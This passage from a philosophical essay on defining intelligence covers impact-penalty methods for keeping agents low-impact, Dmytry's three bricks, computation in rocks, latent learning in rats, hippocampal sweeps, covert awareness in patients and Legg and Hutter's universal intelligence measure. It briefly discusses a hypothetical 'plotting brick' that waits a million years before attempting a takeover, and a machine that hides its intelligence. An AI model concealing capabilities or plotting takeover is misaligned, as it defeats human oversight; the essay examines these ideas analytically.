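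adjusted reward = reward − λ × (penalty ÷ scale)

The penalty is the sum of the absolute differences for all the auxiliary goals. The scale can be the total the agent could attain by doing nothing, and λ sets how much impact matters.

For the drain, suppose the auxiliary goals are fetching firewood, mowing the lawn and painting the fence, and the robots expect to achieve them to the following degrees:

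| Auxiliary goal | After doing nothing | After digging the trench | After using the rod |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch firewood | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Mow the lawn | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| Paint the fence | 12 | 15 | 12 |
| **Total difference from doing nothing** | 0 | 0 + 5 + 3 = 8 | 0 + 2 + 0 = 2 |

The scale is 10 + 10 + 12 = 32. If λ is 16, the penalty is 16 × 8/32 = 4 for the trench and 16 × 2/32 = 1 for the rod, which are the impacts we started with.

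Digging the trench makes the robot better able to paint the fence, perhaps because it had to get the key to the tool shed, and the rule penalizes this gain too. Penalizing gains as well as losses helps avoid giving an agent a reason to manipulate or protect particular abilities.

Even "size of change" has no single obvious meaning. This rule defines it by how much the change affects what the agent itself is able to do, not by how much matter the agent moves. A robot could shift ten tonnes of sand from one end of a beach to the other and receive almost no penalty, if this made no difference to what it could do afterwards. It would receive a large penalty if it turned one key and locked itself out of the house.

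The method seems to work in small worlds. The abstract of *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), which *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reproduces, reports tests on a range of gridworlds, simple environments made of squares. The agents behaved cautiously and still did their jobs, even when the researchers generated the auxiliary goals at random, without any information about what people wanted. Random goals can work because an agent that wrecks its surroundings makes many different goals harder to reach.

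Turner and colleagues then tried the method in larger environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which each cell lives or dies depending on its neighbours, so a small disturbance can spread far. A single random auxiliary goal was enough for the agent to finish its task and avoid many side effects, with modest overhead.

These experiments show that an agent can learn to complete tasks while disturbing little else, which is enough for Dmytry's argument. That doesn't mean anyone has a satisfactory general definition of impact. The review *Low impact agency* (2023) finds many theoretical and practical problems in building such agents, and even in defining low impact.

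### Three bricks

If the weight on impact is high enough, both robots stand motionless in the garden, and an onlooker can't tell them from garden ornaments. Dmytry took this to its limit with three bricks:

- an ordinary brick that just sits there
- a brick of computronium, an imaginary material that is as good as possible at computing, which contains an entire society whose members have decided that nothing exists outside the brick
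- a brick that is plotting to take over the world but hasn't made a move yet, and is patient enough to wait another million years, safely in orbit

None of the three has had any effect on the world so far, except that a brick that computes uses energy and gives off heat, as an electric heater also does. Someone who holds the external view can still distinguish some of them, depending on whether they consider dispositions or capacities.

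| | Inert brick | Inhabited brick | Plotting brick |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it has done | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| What it would in fact do | Nothing | Nothing, unless the inhabitants change their minds | Nothing for a million years, then an attack |
| What it could do with a screen, a keyboard and the will to use them | Nothing | Perhaps hold a conversation | Perhaps hold a conversation |

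Block's strongest version of the external view judges systems by their capacities, so it can count the inhabited brick as intelligent. A version that couldn't would be hard to defend, since some real patients understand what people say to them but can't respond. But the more we have to add to a system before it does anything, the less we are judging it by what it does. With enough rewiring, an inert brick could hold a conversation too, and we would then want to say that the wiring was intelligent, not the brick. To say this, we need some idea of what was in the brick before we rewired it.

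Dmytry wrote that the internal operation "shouldn't really be very relevant in theory", but offered the bricks as examples of why it is relevant in practice. The other commenter agreed with the theory, writing that operations that affect nothing outside a box are "of at-best-problematic relevance to anything outside that box".

This is a reasonable objection to caring about what is inside a box, but it doesn't show that nothing in there is intelligent. If a letter in French burns before anyone reads it, its contents make no difference to anybody, but it was still in French. Someone who holds the internal view can therefore accept the objection completely. But they can't use the importance of a brick's contents to argue that intelligence consists in them, so the plotting brick helps Dmytry less than it seems to.

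The plotting brick matters to us because of what it will do. If we knew that it would plot for ever and never act, we could leave it in orbit and forget about it. A defender of the external view can count the future effects that make it dangerous. But the brick does show where we might have to look for evidence. Its behaviour will reveal nothing for a million years, so anyone who wants a warning has to open it or find out how it was made. This is an extreme version of the engineer's situation, in which intelligence is defined by performance and the engineer reads the code to predict that performance.

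Looking inside might not be enough, either. In another LessWrong post, *recognizing intelligence*, someone finds a machine, has no idea what it is doing, and still recognizes it as the product of an alien intelligence. A sceptical reader asked about beaches, where the grains of sand are often close to spherical although nobody made them that way. Even if the finder is right, they have only learned that the machine's maker was intelligent. An intricate brick might be plotting something, or it might be an inert object that an intelligent being made.

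The inhabited brick will never do anything to us, so it can't matter in the way the plotting brick does. It could only matter morally. "Relevance to anything outside" covers only the brick's effects on the world, but people outside can still affect what is in it. If people live in the brick, smashing it to make gravel would kill them all.

One person in the thread, discussing computer games, mentioned that normal players of *The Sims* lock a character in a room with no food, bed or toilet, and leave the television blaring until the character dies. Another replied that killing an unreal character can be fun, but that this no longer held when they imagined a "sufficiently real" one, such as an uploaded person, whose mind runs on a computer. On that view, what happens inside a computer can matter a great deal even if the computer outputs nothing.

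But this reaction seems to depend on whether the inhabitants can suffer, not on how clever they are. A brick full of frightened mice might deserve more care than a brick full of brilliant theorem-provers that feel nothing. So the inhabited brick gives us a reason to care what goes on inside systems, but little reason to define intelligence by it.

### Does a brick compute anything in particular?

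So far we have assumed that one brick contains a society and another doesn't. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that the physical facts about an object don't settle what it computes. If they are right, the internal view may have no basis for distinguishing the bricks.

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle argued that on the standard definition of computation, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar. The wall contains so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements will have the same structure as the program.

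Putnam had offered a proof of a similar claim in *Representation and Reality* (1988). Take a very simple program that alternates between two states, A and B, once a minute, so that over seven minutes it goes A, B, A, B, A, B, A. Now watch a rock for seven minutes. It warms or cools a little and its atoms jiggle, so its exact physical condition is different each minute. Call the seven conditions r1 to r7, and define:

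- A = r1 or r3 or r5 or r7
- B = r2 or r4 or r6

By these definitions, the rock has gone through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, so it has run the program. The same trick works for any other program of this type, because we can choose the definitions to fit it.

If the trick is legitimate, it is a serious problem for anyone who thinks intelligence is a kind of computation. Every brick would be choosing from a giant space of courses of action by some criterion, and also not doing so. Putnam meant this as a problem for functionalism, the theory, which he had done much to develop, that having a mind is a matter of having the right pattern of internal states. Searle concluded that something is a computer only relative to someone who uses or interprets it as one. He kept a form of the internal view, because he thought minds depend on the biology of the brain and not on any program.

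David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that running a program takes more than going through the right sequence once. A system running the alternating program, for example, would have gone to A if it had started in B. Putnam's definitions cover only the seven conditions that the rock passed through, so they don't specify what the rock would have done from any other.

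Chalmers then found this requirement too weak on its own. Suppose an object contains a reliable clock and a dial. The clock puts the object into a new condition at every tick, and the dial's position records which starting state we chose. With both, we can write definitions that give the right sequence from every starting state, even though the object does nothing more interesting than keep time.

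His solution was to look at the parts. Most programs that interest us have many small pieces of memory that affect each other, rather than a single state such as A or B. A simple example is a program with two switches, P and Q, and a rule that P copies Q every minute. For an object to run it, one part of the object has to correspond to P and a different part to Q. If you flip the part for Q, the part for P has to follow a minute later. A program with 1,000 switches has about 10³⁰¹ possible combinations, and the object's parts have to respond correctly from every one of them. A wall has plenty of molecules, but there is no reason to think they are connected in this way.

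Chalmers accepts that every object runs some program, since a program that stays in one state forever is easy to run, but he denies that every object runs every program. This seems to me the important distinction for the bricks.

 The inert brick computes something trivial, and the inhabited brick computes a society.

The reply also explains why the screen in the earlier table is a fair test. A follower of Putnam could build a screen that showed a society inside the inert brick by assigning a picture to each of the brick's physical states. But the follower would have to draw all the pictures, and nobody on the screen would react sensibly if you poked the brick. A viewer built for the inhabited brick on Monday would still work on Tuesday, because the society is in the brick and not in the viewer. People can still argue about what counts as a separate part, but they would have to divide the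 inert brick in a very strange way to find a society in it.

Chalmers's answer makes the internal view look a little more like the external view. What a brick computes depends on what its parts would do in circumstances that may never arise. The careful external view also depends on hypothetical behavior, but of the whole system, given inputs it may never receive. Both views rely on dispositions, but they disagree about whether the dispositions of the parts count.

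Stephen Wolfram, in *A New Kind of Science*, raises a difficulty that this answer doesn't remove. He considers three features that people might take as marks of true intelligence, whatever it is made of, and argues that each of them turns up in systems nobody would call intelligent:

- **Learning and memory.** A fluid can carve a lasting pattern into a solid surface, and the pattern then affects how the system behaves.
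- **Adaptation to complex situations.** A fluid that flows around a complicated object minimizes the energy it dissipates.
- **Handling abstractions.** Once we think of a system as computing, we can treat features of the computation as abstract representations of its input.

The third example depends on how we choose to describe the system, so Chalmers's reply may have some force against it. The fluid's memory doesn't depend on our description, because the channel physically exists and guides the water. Even the inert brick has a memory in this sense, because water that freezes in a crack widens it, which lets in more water the next winter.

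Dmytry's definition handles this better than the marks Wolfram lists. The water doesn't generate several possible paths, compare them and pick one, and the crack in the brick doesn't compare anything. But Wolfram would probably not be satisfied, because he guesses that no general definition of intelligence will work. He thinks any usable definition will have to rely on rather specific details of human intelligence. He compares intelligence to life, which people once thought they could recognize in practically anything that moved by itself and responded to stimuli. If he is right, a usable definition might exclude Block's Martians, who are intelligent but don't work as we do.

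## Rats and patients whose abilities did not show in behaviour

Dmytry could stipulate what was in his bricks, but we have to find out what is going on inside real animals and people, usually by watching what they do. In 1930 the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran an experiment in which rats' behaviour would have misled an observer about their abilities for ten days.

### Ten days without food

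Their maze was a chain of fourteen T-shaped junctions. At each junction one arm led onwards and the other was a dead end. Every rat ran the maze once a day, and the psychologists counted its wrong turns. All the rats were hungry, as the group labels in Tufts University's *Discovery of the Learning/Performance distinction* make clear, but they didn't all find food:

- The first group found food at the end of the maze every day.
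- The second group never found any.
- The third group found nothing for ten days, and then found food from day 11 onwards.

The first group's errors fell steadily. The second group improved over 17 days, "but not by much", according to Macmillan's *Latent Learning*. The third group did about as badly as the second until day 11. On day 12 its errors dropped sharply, and Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze* reports that from then on it performed as well as the rats that had found food every day.

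The rats in the third group first found food at the end of their run on day 11, so by the start of day 12 they had been rewarded once and the first group eleven times. If reward taught an animal the right response, as many psychologists then thought, the third group should have been about as good on day 12 as the first group was on day 2. Tolman and Honzik concluded that the rats had learned the layout during the unrewarded days and hadn't used it because they had no reason to. Tolman called this latent learning and called what the rats had acquired a cognitive map.

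The second group is more striking for our question. Those rats spent their first ten days exactly as the third group did, so they had presumably learned the maze too. But they kept wandering into dead ends until the experiment finished, and someone who watched only them would have had no reason to suspect that they knew the maze.

Behaviourist psychologists, who wanted to explain behaviour by links between stimuli and responses, had two main replies. One was that the "unrewarded" rats were in fact rewarded for reaching the end, for example by being lifted out of the maze. The second group's slight improvement fits this, but such a weak reward doesn't explain why the third group caught up overnight. The other reply, which Clark Hull built into his later theory, was that rats form habits by running the maze, and food determines how strongly they act on those habits. This explains the sudden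 drop in errors without assuming that the rats had a mental map. But anyone who gives this reply accepts Tolman and Honzik's point that an animal can learn something without showing it.

A philosophical behaviourist can explain the rats more easily. Block describes Gilbert Ryle's view that brittleness is just the fact that a thing breaks easily, not a hidden cause of its breaking. A glass can therefore be brittle without ever breaking. On this view, the rats' ability on day 10 was just the fact that they would run the maze well if they found food in it. Food is an input, so the rats had the ability if we define it by dispositions to behave, but not if we define it by actual behaviour.

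The experiment also leaves open how the rats used what they had learned. They evidently had a world model, in the sense of information from which they could predict where a turn would lead. But on day 12 a rat might have compared routes or recalled fourteen turns in order, much as the navigation device copies a row from its list. The rats' errors are consistent with both, so researchers had to look inside the rat to find out which it was.

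### Reading a route from a rat's brain

The hippocampus, a part of the brain that is important for memory, contains place cells, each of which fires mostly when the animal is in one particular spot. Researchers first let a rat run around while they record how often each cell fires in each place. Then they can work backwards and estimate a location from the firing. The standard formula, which assumes that the cells fire independently and that every place is equally likely to begin with, is

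P(place *x*, given the spikes) ∝ f₁(*x*)^n₁ × f₂(*x*)^n₂ × … × e^(−τ × (f₁(*x*) + f₂(*x*) + …))

where f₁(*x*) is the first cell's usual firing rate at *x*, n₁ is the number of times it has just fired, and τ is the length of the time window. Suppose one cell fires 20 times a second at the goal and once a second at the start, and a second cell does the reverse. In a window of 20 milliseconds, the first cell fires once and the second doesn't fire. The rates add up to 21 in both places, so the last factor is the same for both, and the goal comes out 20 times as likely as the start.

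Sometimes the formula gives the goal while the rat is still sitting at the start. Adam Johnson and David Redish published recordings of this happening at choice points in 2007, and *On the use of cognitive maps* (Johnson, 2008) describes them at length. In one of the mazes, a tone signalled whether the rat should turn left or right at a single junction. When rats stopped there, cells that normally fire further along the maze became active in the order they would if the rat were running forwards from the junction. Each of these spikes had looked like noise on its own. The sequences tended to accompany vicarious trial and error, in which a rat at a junction looks one way and then the other before it moves.

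In *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals* (2013), Pfeiffer and Foster looked for a closer link between such sequences and what the rat did next. Four rats searched a two-metre-square arena with 36 small wells in the floor. Chocolate milk appeared alternately in a random well and in a "home" well, which changed every day. For the first 19 trials of a day, the random well was never the same twice, so each trip home had a combination of start and destination that was new that day.

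The researchers recorded up to 250 cells at once. While a rat was standing still, bursts of firing lasting about a tenth of a second traced paths 40 centimetres to two metres long. When the rat was away from home, these paths ended at the home well more often than at any other. They also matched the route the rat was about to take better than the one it had just taken, and this held for the first 19 trials. When the rat was about to go somewhere other than home, the paths tended to go there too. They did not favour the previous random well, which was never the right place to go next.

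### Is it search?

These results resemble the planner's work before the car moves, but the planner generated three routes and selected the quickest, while the recordings in the arena mostly show only the route the rat then took. The rat may have compared that route with others earlier, or it may not have needed to, because the best way home in an open arena is roughly a straight line. Pfeiffer and Foster point out that nobody knew whether the sequences could find the best path around barriers.

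At junctions, researchers have the opposite problem. They find several options represented, but it is less clear that anything selects among them. Kay and colleagues found that as rats ran up the stem of a T-shaped maze, their neural activity represented paths down the left and right arms in turn, several times a second, but didn't predict which arm they would choose. Perhaps the selection happens elsewhere in the brain. Other recordings, made in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex at the same time, showed alternatives in the hippocampus and signs of the upcoming choice in the prefrontal cortex, as you would expect if the hippocampus generated the options and selection happened in the prefrontal cortex.

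Two papers from 2026 make the sweeps harder to interpret. In *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation*, Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied five rats in a maze of 61 hexagonal platforms that the experimenters could raise and lower. A rat waited on one platform until two neighbouring ones came up, stepped onto one, and repeated this until it reached the platform with food. The rats often turned around while they waited, so the researchers could separate the direction of the goal from the direction the rat was facing or moving. In about 138,000 sweeps, activity tended to run from the rat's position towards the goal, whichever way the rat faced.

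The sweeps also pointed to the goal more consistently in the last five seconds before a correct choice than before a wrong one, which suggests that they help. But during those seconds the rat didn't yet know which two platforms it would be offered, so the sweeps can't have been a comparison of the two. Their direction didn't match the rat's next movement either. They were more like a compass needle pointing to the goal. If they were reliable, the rat could do well by stepping onto whichever platform lay closer to that direction, which takes much less search than working out a route across the maze.

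Yu and colleagues interpret the sweeps as a possible basis for flexible planning, and one of their findings supports this interpretation. They recorded 537 longer sequences while the rats paused. These also tended to run towards the goal, although the rats could rarely walk straight there, so the sequences weren't simply memories of walks the rats had taken.

Nakano, Barry and Clopath (2026), in *Decoding Medial Entorhinal Cortical Dynamics Produces Planning‐Like Alternations in Hippocampal theta Sequences*, offer an explanation of the left-right sweeps at junctions that doesn't require planning. The entorhinal cortex, which supplies much of the hippocampus's input, has its own rhythm that points ahead and to the left, then ahead and to the right, whether or not the rat has a choice to make. They simulated a rat in a T-shaped maze whose place cells followed this rhythm. Some of the simulated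 sweeps pointed off the track. But the formula for estimating location can only pick places the rat has visited, so it assigned those sweeps to the best-fitting part of the maze, which was the left or right arm, and this made the rat appear to be considering its options.

They then checked recordings from a real rat in an M-shaped maze. The alternation appeared at the junction, on the way back, where the correct turn was always the same, and even at corners where the rat could go only one way. At the junction, entorhinal cells with the matching direction fired about 35 milliseconds before the hippocampal cells. The recordings came from a single animal, and the researchers say they need more.

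The alternation may have an even simpler source. *Firing rate adaptation affords place cell theta sweeps, phase precession, and procession* (Chu, Ji and colleagues, 2024) describes a network model in which cells become less responsive after they fire. Once activity has swept down one arm, the cells for that arm respond less, so the next sweep goes down the other.

The sweeps could still be part of a search even if a mindless process makes them alternate. Newell and Simon described search as a generator plus a test, and the generator can be entirely mechanical, like the planner's code for listing routes. The sweeps would be part of a search if something in the brain evaluates where they lead and acts on the result. Nakano and colleagues allow for this, and they propose testing it with an F-shaped maze, which has both arms on the right. A fixed left-right rhythm couldn't explain activity that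 still alternated between the two arms. If activity didn't alternate between them, and the rats found the F harder than the T, that would suggest that rats use the rhythm when it fits the maze.

The best test would be to interfere with the sequences. Pfeiffer and Foster cite an experiment in which interrupting the bursts that accompany sequences in resting, awake rats impaired their working memory. Nakano and colleagues cite another in which stimulation that disturbs the faster rhythm made rats less accurate if they received it while waiting, but made no difference later, as they ran up to the choice point. This is some evidence against the idea that rats use the sweeps at the junction to decide. Neither experiment changed which path a sequence traced. The case for search would be much stronger if someone could make a rat's sequence end at the wrong well and the rat then went there.

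The recordings are good direct evidence that rats represent places they aren't in, including routes they are about to take. The evidence that they compare several routes and pick the best is more indirect. Even the direct evidence depends partly on behaviour, since researchers learned what each cell stands for by watching where the rat was when the cell fired.

### Patients who answer with their brains

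Some people survive a severe brain injury and open their eyes, but never respond to anything anyone says. Doctors describe many of them as in a vegetative state, meaning awake but showing no sign of awareness. Until the 2000s, the main way to look for such signs was to ask the patient to move a finger or follow a mirror with their eyes. A patient who can't move will fail these tests however well they understand.

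In *Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State* (2006), Adrian Owen and colleagues describe a 23-year-old woman who had been unresponsive for five months after a road accident. They scanned her brain while asking her to imagine playing tennis and, at other times, walking through the rooms of her house. In healthy people, imagining tennis activates an area involved in planning movements, and imagining walking around at home activates areas involved in finding one's way. The woman's scans showed the same two patterns, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart from those of healthy volunteers.

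Critics suggested that the word "tennis" might have triggered the patient's brain activity automatically. Owen and colleagues replied that the activity lasted the full thirty seconds, until they told her to rest, whereas automatic reactions to a word fade quickly. To sustain it, she had to understand the request, remember it and keep acting on it.

In a later study, Martin Monti and colleagues (2010) found that five of 54 patients with disorders of consciousness could change their brain activity on request. They then asked one of these patients simple yes-or-no questions about his life, including one about his father's name, and told him to imagine playing tennis for one answer and walking around for the other. He answered five of six questions correctly. On the sixth, the scan showed hardly any activity, so the researchers could not determine his answer.

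The largest study is *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (2024), by Yelena Bodien and colleagues. Six centres in several countries tested 353 patients with functional MRI, which tracks blood flow in the brain, EEG, which records electrical activity from the scalp, or both. Researchers asked the patients to imagine an action, such as playing tennis or opening and closing a hand, and to stop when told.

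| | Patients | Followed the task in the scan or EEG | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No visible response to commands | 241 | 60 | 25% |
| Visible response to commands | 112 | 43 | 38% |

Doctors had watched the patients in the second row follow a spoken command, yet 62% of them failed the brain test. So failing it is weak evidence that a patient can't understand. If the test missed the same proportion of the 241 patients who didn't visibly respond, about 156 of them, almost two thirds, could follow commands, though only 60 passed. I wouldn't trust this estimate much, because a person who can squeeze a hand once may be unable to keep imagining tennis for half a minute, and the two groups had different injuries.

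Tests for faint brain responses can also produce false positives, because the result depends heavily on the method used to detect them. In 2011 Damian Cruse and colleagues reported that three of 16 vegetative patients showed EEG signs of following instructions to imagine squeezing a hand or wiggling their toes. Andrew Goldfine and colleagues reanalysed the data and argued that the statistical method relied on assumptions that the recordings didn't meet.

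The rats in Tolman and Honzik's third group eventually showed in their running what they had learned, and some patients later give similar evidence by recovering. Jan Claassen and colleagues (2019) tested 104 unresponsive patients with EEG, most of them within days of the injury. Sixteen showed activity in response to commands. A year later, 44% of those sixteen could look after themselves for at least eight hours at a time, compared with 14% of the others. The EEG test picked up something that the bedside examination missed, but this may not have been understanding of the commands, because a less damaged brain might both produce more EEG activity and recover better.

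### Is a scanner one more output channel?

Owen's patient could understand English before the scanner detected it. Judging her by her actual behaviour, meaning movement and speech, would wrongly imply that she had no abilities.

A defender of the external view can reply that the scanner gave patients a new way to respond. People who can't speak sometimes answer by blinking, and we count blinking as behaviour. Monti's patient answered questions by thinking about tennis. If someone had wired the scanner to two lamps, marked "yes" and "no", his family could have talked to him without knowing any neuroscience.

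I find this convincing for the patients, but a defender of the external view can't count everything an instrument detects inside a system as output. That would include the contents of the navigation device's memory, and the internal and external views would no longer disagree. The lamps suggest counting a signal as output only if it varies suitably with what people ask, so that someone could learn to read it without knowing how the system works. The tennis scans meet this test, but the rats' sequences don't, because a rat doesn't produce them in reply to anybody and we can read them only because we have mapped its cells. If the way rats choose routes turns out to matter to whether they are intelligent, then they are a much stronger objection to the external view than the patients are.

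### Paralysis and pretence

The scanner reply works only for patients whose brain activity can be read. Philosophers had for decades been using the harder case of a completely paralysed person who has no way to respond. Block combines this case with two others to assess how strongly such examples count against judging intelligence by behaviour.

Hilary Putnam imagined a community of "super-super-spartans" who feel pain as we do but have so much self-control that, as a matter of psychological law, they never show it. We can also imagine people who feel no pain but pretend perfectly that they do. So a disposition to wince and cry out is neither necessary nor sufficient for pain.

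The third is Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach's argument that what a mental state disposes you to do depends on your other mental states. A man who wants an ice cream will normally take one if you hold it out, but not if he thinks it is axle grease, or if he doesn't want to owe you a favour. Similarly, someone who groans may be in pain and have ordinary desires, or may be in no pain but have an overwhelming desire to seem in pain.

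Block points out that, for intelligence, these arguments show that a disposition to behave intelligently isn't necessary, but not that it is insufficient. An intelligent person can be paralysed or pretend to be stupid. An intelligent machine might never act intelligently because its programmers had made it believe that doing so was against its interests. But Block asks, "how could an unintelligent system perfectly pretend to be intelligent?" Wanting to seem clever doesn't enable a dim student to get the answers right.

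Replacing dispositions with capacities then answers the objection that did work, that someone can have an ability without being disposed to show it. The paralysed person can't use their capacities and the perfect fool doesn't want to, but both still have them, as the French speaker did when she lost her voice. Block's example is curare, a poison that paralyses the muscles and so blocks a capacity without removing it. The rats that never found food also had the capacity to run the maze well and lacked only a motive.

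Patients raise a more practical version of the problem with rewiring the inert brick. Two patients might both be silent, one because an injury cut the pathways from the brain to the muscles, and the other because an injury destroyed the areas needed to understand speech. We want to say that only the first has kept the capacity to answer questions, but a surgeon who could repair any tissue would get answers from both. To distinguish the patients, we have to say that the first repair restores a way to express the ability, while the second restores the ability itself.

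Doctors already draw this line physiologically when they distinguish damage to the motor pathways from damage to the cortex, but they are still judging which parts of the brain do the thinking.

None of these cases is evidence against the claim that the capacity is enough for intelligence, since in all of them the ability is present and the behaviour is missing. Block needs a counterexample that has the capacity but lacks intelligence. His machine with stored answers is meant to be one.

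## Two formulas: reward across all environments, and search compared with chance

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives the most exact definition that Block's machine would have to be a counterexample to. It puts each part of its summary definition, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", into mathematics. *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0* (Chis-Ciure and Levin, 2025) proposes another formula, which compares an organism's search with blind chance. This formula might seem to suit the internal view better because it involves search.

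### From a coin game to a formula

Legg and Hutter imagine an agent and an environment that take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, a number from 0 to 1, and the agent replies with an action. In one of their examples, somebody tosses two fifty-cent coins, and the player keeps both by correctly guessing how many heads will come up. The guess is the action, how the coins land is the observation, and the dollar is the reward. Fair coins give one head half the time, and no heads or two heads a quarter of the time each, so the best player always guesses one. If the coins are badly bent, a good player will notice after a while and change the guess.

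The agent π is a rule that assigns a probability to each action, based on everything that has happened so far. The environment μ is a similar rule for the next observation and reward.

The agent learns its goal from the reward. Legg and Hutter wanted to give agents many different goals but couldn't assume that the agents would understand language, since even a dog can't follow an explanation. So they borrowed the method of animal trainers, who give treats for the right behaviour and leave the animal to work out what to do.

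Next we need a score for how well an agent does in one environment. If we add up rewards, which agent scores higher may depend on when we stop. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 on every turn. Another experiments for 80 turns, earning 0.2 on average, then earns 1.0 every time. After 100 turns the totals are 90 and 36, but after 1,000 turns they are 900 and 936. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a stopping point by admitting only environments where the total reward never exceeds 1, however long the game lasts. The value *V* is the agent's expected total reward in an environment, averaged over chance events, so it always lies between 0 and 1.

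Legg and Hutter take "a wide range of environments" to mean every environment that a computer could simulate, including random ones. There are infinitely many, so they can't all count equally, and Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones. They measure an environment's complexity, *K*, by the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has a low *K*, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. The results of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly have an enormous *K*, because no program much shorter than the list of results can print them. An environment's weight is 2^(−*K*), so each extra bit of complexity halves the weight.

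Simple environments get more weight because an intelligent agent should prefer simple explanations. Most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. But the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values of *k*, and then it gives 58. Both answers fit the numbers, yet intelligence tests mark 10 as correct. With these weights, an agent that bets on simple patterns does better on average.

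Putting these parts together gives the agent's universal intelligence, Υ:

Υ(π) = the sum, over all environments μ, of 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

Suppose there were only three environments. A specialist is perfect in the most complex one and useless elsewhere, while a generalist is mediocre everywhere:

| Environment | *K* | Weight | Specialist's *V* | Generalist's *V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.5 |
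| Medium | 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Complex | 3 | 1/8 | 1 | 0.2 |
| **Weighted total** | | | **0.125** | **0.4** |

The generalist scores more than three times as high. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter give Deep Blue a very low score. It plays chess superbly, but chess is one environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue does nothing useful in the others. They rank it below a very basic learning program that keeps a table of its actions and the rewards that followed. Nine times out of ten, this program repeats the action that has brought the best reward, and otherwise it acts at random.

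Legg and Hutter's ranking has some merit. They point out that if the rules of chess changed tomorrow, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers rebuilt it. Someone who equates intelligence with search would reverse the ranking, because the table program never compares plans.

Planning does raise an agent's score in environments where it leads to more reward. Another of their examples is a playground slide. Resting at the bottom earns a small reward each turn. Climbing earns nothing, but sliding down on the next turn earns much more. If the agent rests for the first two turns, it gets 1/32 + 1/64, or about 0.05. If it climbs and slides, it gets 0 + 1/4 = 0.25. An agent that considers only the next reward rests at the bottom, apart from occasional random climbs, while an agent that looks two turns ahead climbs. The second agent scores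 higher only because it gets more reward, since the formula doesn't measure whether an agent looks ahead.

### Measuring it

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly. There are infinitely many environments, and mathematicians have proved that no program can work out *K* in every case. *K* also depends on which programming language, or "reference machine", we use to measure program length. If we chose a language in which the complex environment in the table had the shortest description and the simple one the longest, their weights would swap, and the specialist would score 0.5 and the generalist about 0.29. Legg and Hutter concede that changing the language can change the ranking. They expect the effect to be small for agents that cope with many environments, but say that nobody has found an elegant way to pick one language as the right one.

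Legg and Hutter accept that Υ can't be computed because they separate the constitutive question of what intelligence is from the evidential question of how to test for it. They answer both by looking at an agent's effects on the world. They compare defining intelligence to defining randomness. A sequence of numbers is random, roughly, if it has no pattern at all, and nobody can check for every possible pattern. If we defined randomness as passing a fixed list of tests, someone could build a sequence with an obvious pattern that passed them all. Similarly, they suggest estimating Υ by testing an agent in a large sample of environments, without redefining intelligence as success in that sample.

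Their formula has no term for how an agent chooses its actions. They write that it "places no limits on the internal workings of the agent", so the agent π could be a learning program, a person pressing buttons or, as they say in answer to Block, an absurdly large table. Ricardo Gudwin, whom they cite, defines intelligence much as they do but thinks testing for it requires examining the system's architecture. They reply that they don't care whether an agent looks intelligent on the inside.

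### Does efficiency belong in the definition?

The inventor Ray Kurzweil defines intelligence as the ability to make the best use of limited resources, "including time", to achieve goals. Yudkowsky's amended definition also divides success by resources. Legg and Hutter think such conditions are either superfluous or wrong. If resources are always limited, every real agent already has to cope with that, so the definition needn't mention it. And if somebody discovered a vastly more powerful way of computing, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent.

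They also ask us to imagine a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a human. We wouldn't call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was much smaller. This is a good objection to dividing by resources. A rat's brain weighs about two grams and a human's about 1,350, so dividing by brain weight would make the rat several hundred times as intelligent as we are.

The rat uses less hardware, but a thinker can also use fewer steps. Most teachers would say Newell and Simon's algebra student shows more intelligence than one who tries number after number. Legg and Hutter's formula scores both students equally if they always give the same answers.

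Their formula does favor an agent that needs fewer turns to learn an environment, because it collects more reward. They call such an agent "data efficient". But the formula counts turns, not seconds. The environment waits for each action, so an agent that thinks for a thousand years before every guess in the coin game has the same *V* as one that makes the same guesses at once. This weakens the claim that it is superfluous to mention limited resources, because every real agent has limited time and the formula ignores how long an agent takes.

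### Bored children and hostile games

Legg and Hutter didn't want to treat every success as a sign of intelligence. In one of their examples, a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to the first and asks, "Yes or no?" If you say yes, he gives you the note, and if you say no, he keeps it. By the thirteenth note any sensible player says yes. But the man will shoot anyone who says yes to the thirteenth note, so a player who wasn't intelligent enough to spot the pattern might say no and survive, through what they call "dumb luck".

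The dim player reasons worse but gets the better result. The formula handles this by averaging across games. For each game in which "yes" to the thirteenth note is fatal, there is another, about as simple, in which "no" is fatal, and these exceptions roughly cancel out. The plain game without a gun has a shorter program than either, so it has more weight in the average, and the player who spots the pattern wins it.

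*On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) makes a similar complaint about judging intelligence by rewards. In the marshmallow experiment, children who put off eating a marshmallow could get more later. If a child ends up with more, Chen argues, we can't tell whether the child planned this or wanted to eat the marshmallow at once and failed to do so by mistake. This is a fair warning about a single test, but a child who only got good results by mistake would do badly over many different tests.

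Agents that don't want the reward are harder to deal with. In 2021 a reader called Linch raised this problem in the comments on *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), a report by the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Linch's example was a child who takes Raven's matrices, a test in which you complete patterns of shapes, without any interest in it, and who may get a low score despite being able to solve the puzzles. Chen adds that in a puzzle game an AI may play only for points while a person gives up some points to have more fun, so their scores don't measure the same thing.

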